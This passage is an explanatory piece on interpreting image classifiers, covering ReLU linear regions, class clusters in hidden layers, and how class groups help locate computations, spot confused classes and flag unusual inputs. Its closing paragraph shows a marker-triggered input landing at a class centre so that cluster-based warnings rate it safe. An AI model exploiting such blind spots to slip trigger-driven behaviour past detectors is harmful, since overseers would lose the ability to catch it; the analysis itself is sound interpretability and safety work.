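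The region view has an advantage over clustering because the regions and their formulas reproduce the network's output exactly. But every ReLU network has such regions, even one with random weights, so their existence explains nothing about a particular network. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of units. Black and colleagues handle this by grouping similar on/off patterns, which brings back the problems of clustering. They acknowledge that the view does not yet divide a network's work into parts that can be understood separately, and they are unsure whether its benefits justify the extra complexity.

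### Where class groups are useful

Even when class groups don't explain how a network computes, they can help researchers decide where to look. In the ResNet152 that Doimo and colleagues studied, nearly all the class clusters appeared in nine layers, so an experimenter who wants to know how they form would start by ablating there. In the MNIST challenge, the V-shaped plot showed a layer where two directions captured about 90% of the variation, which made the search through the weights manageable.

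Class groups also help show which classes a network confuses, as Majhi's overlap scores and the maps by Pardo and colleagues did for digits. An engineer can use them to decide which classes need more training images. This can work even if the groups do not explain how the network computes, because the engineer can test whether adding images of 4s and 9s reduces the errors.

Unusual inputs are a third case, and Lee's stored patterns are one way to detect them. *Probing Network Decisions* (2025) describes a small network that takes a classifier's hidden-layer activations as input and predicts whether the classifier's answer will be right. When it predicted a right answer, the classifier tended to give its top class a higher probability. The paper takes this as a sign that the small network detects the classifier's uncertainty. One could check whether it detects errors better than the top probability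 alone, which requires no extra computation.

Such warnings work only for inputs that end up away from the usual groups. In the marker network, the altered image (1, 1, −1) lands at exactly (0, 2), the centre of class B. Its nearest neighbours all belong to class B, its distance to the class mean is zero and its on/off pattern is typical. A warning system based on class groups would therefore rate this answer as safe, even though the answer depends only on the marker and not on the rest of the image.
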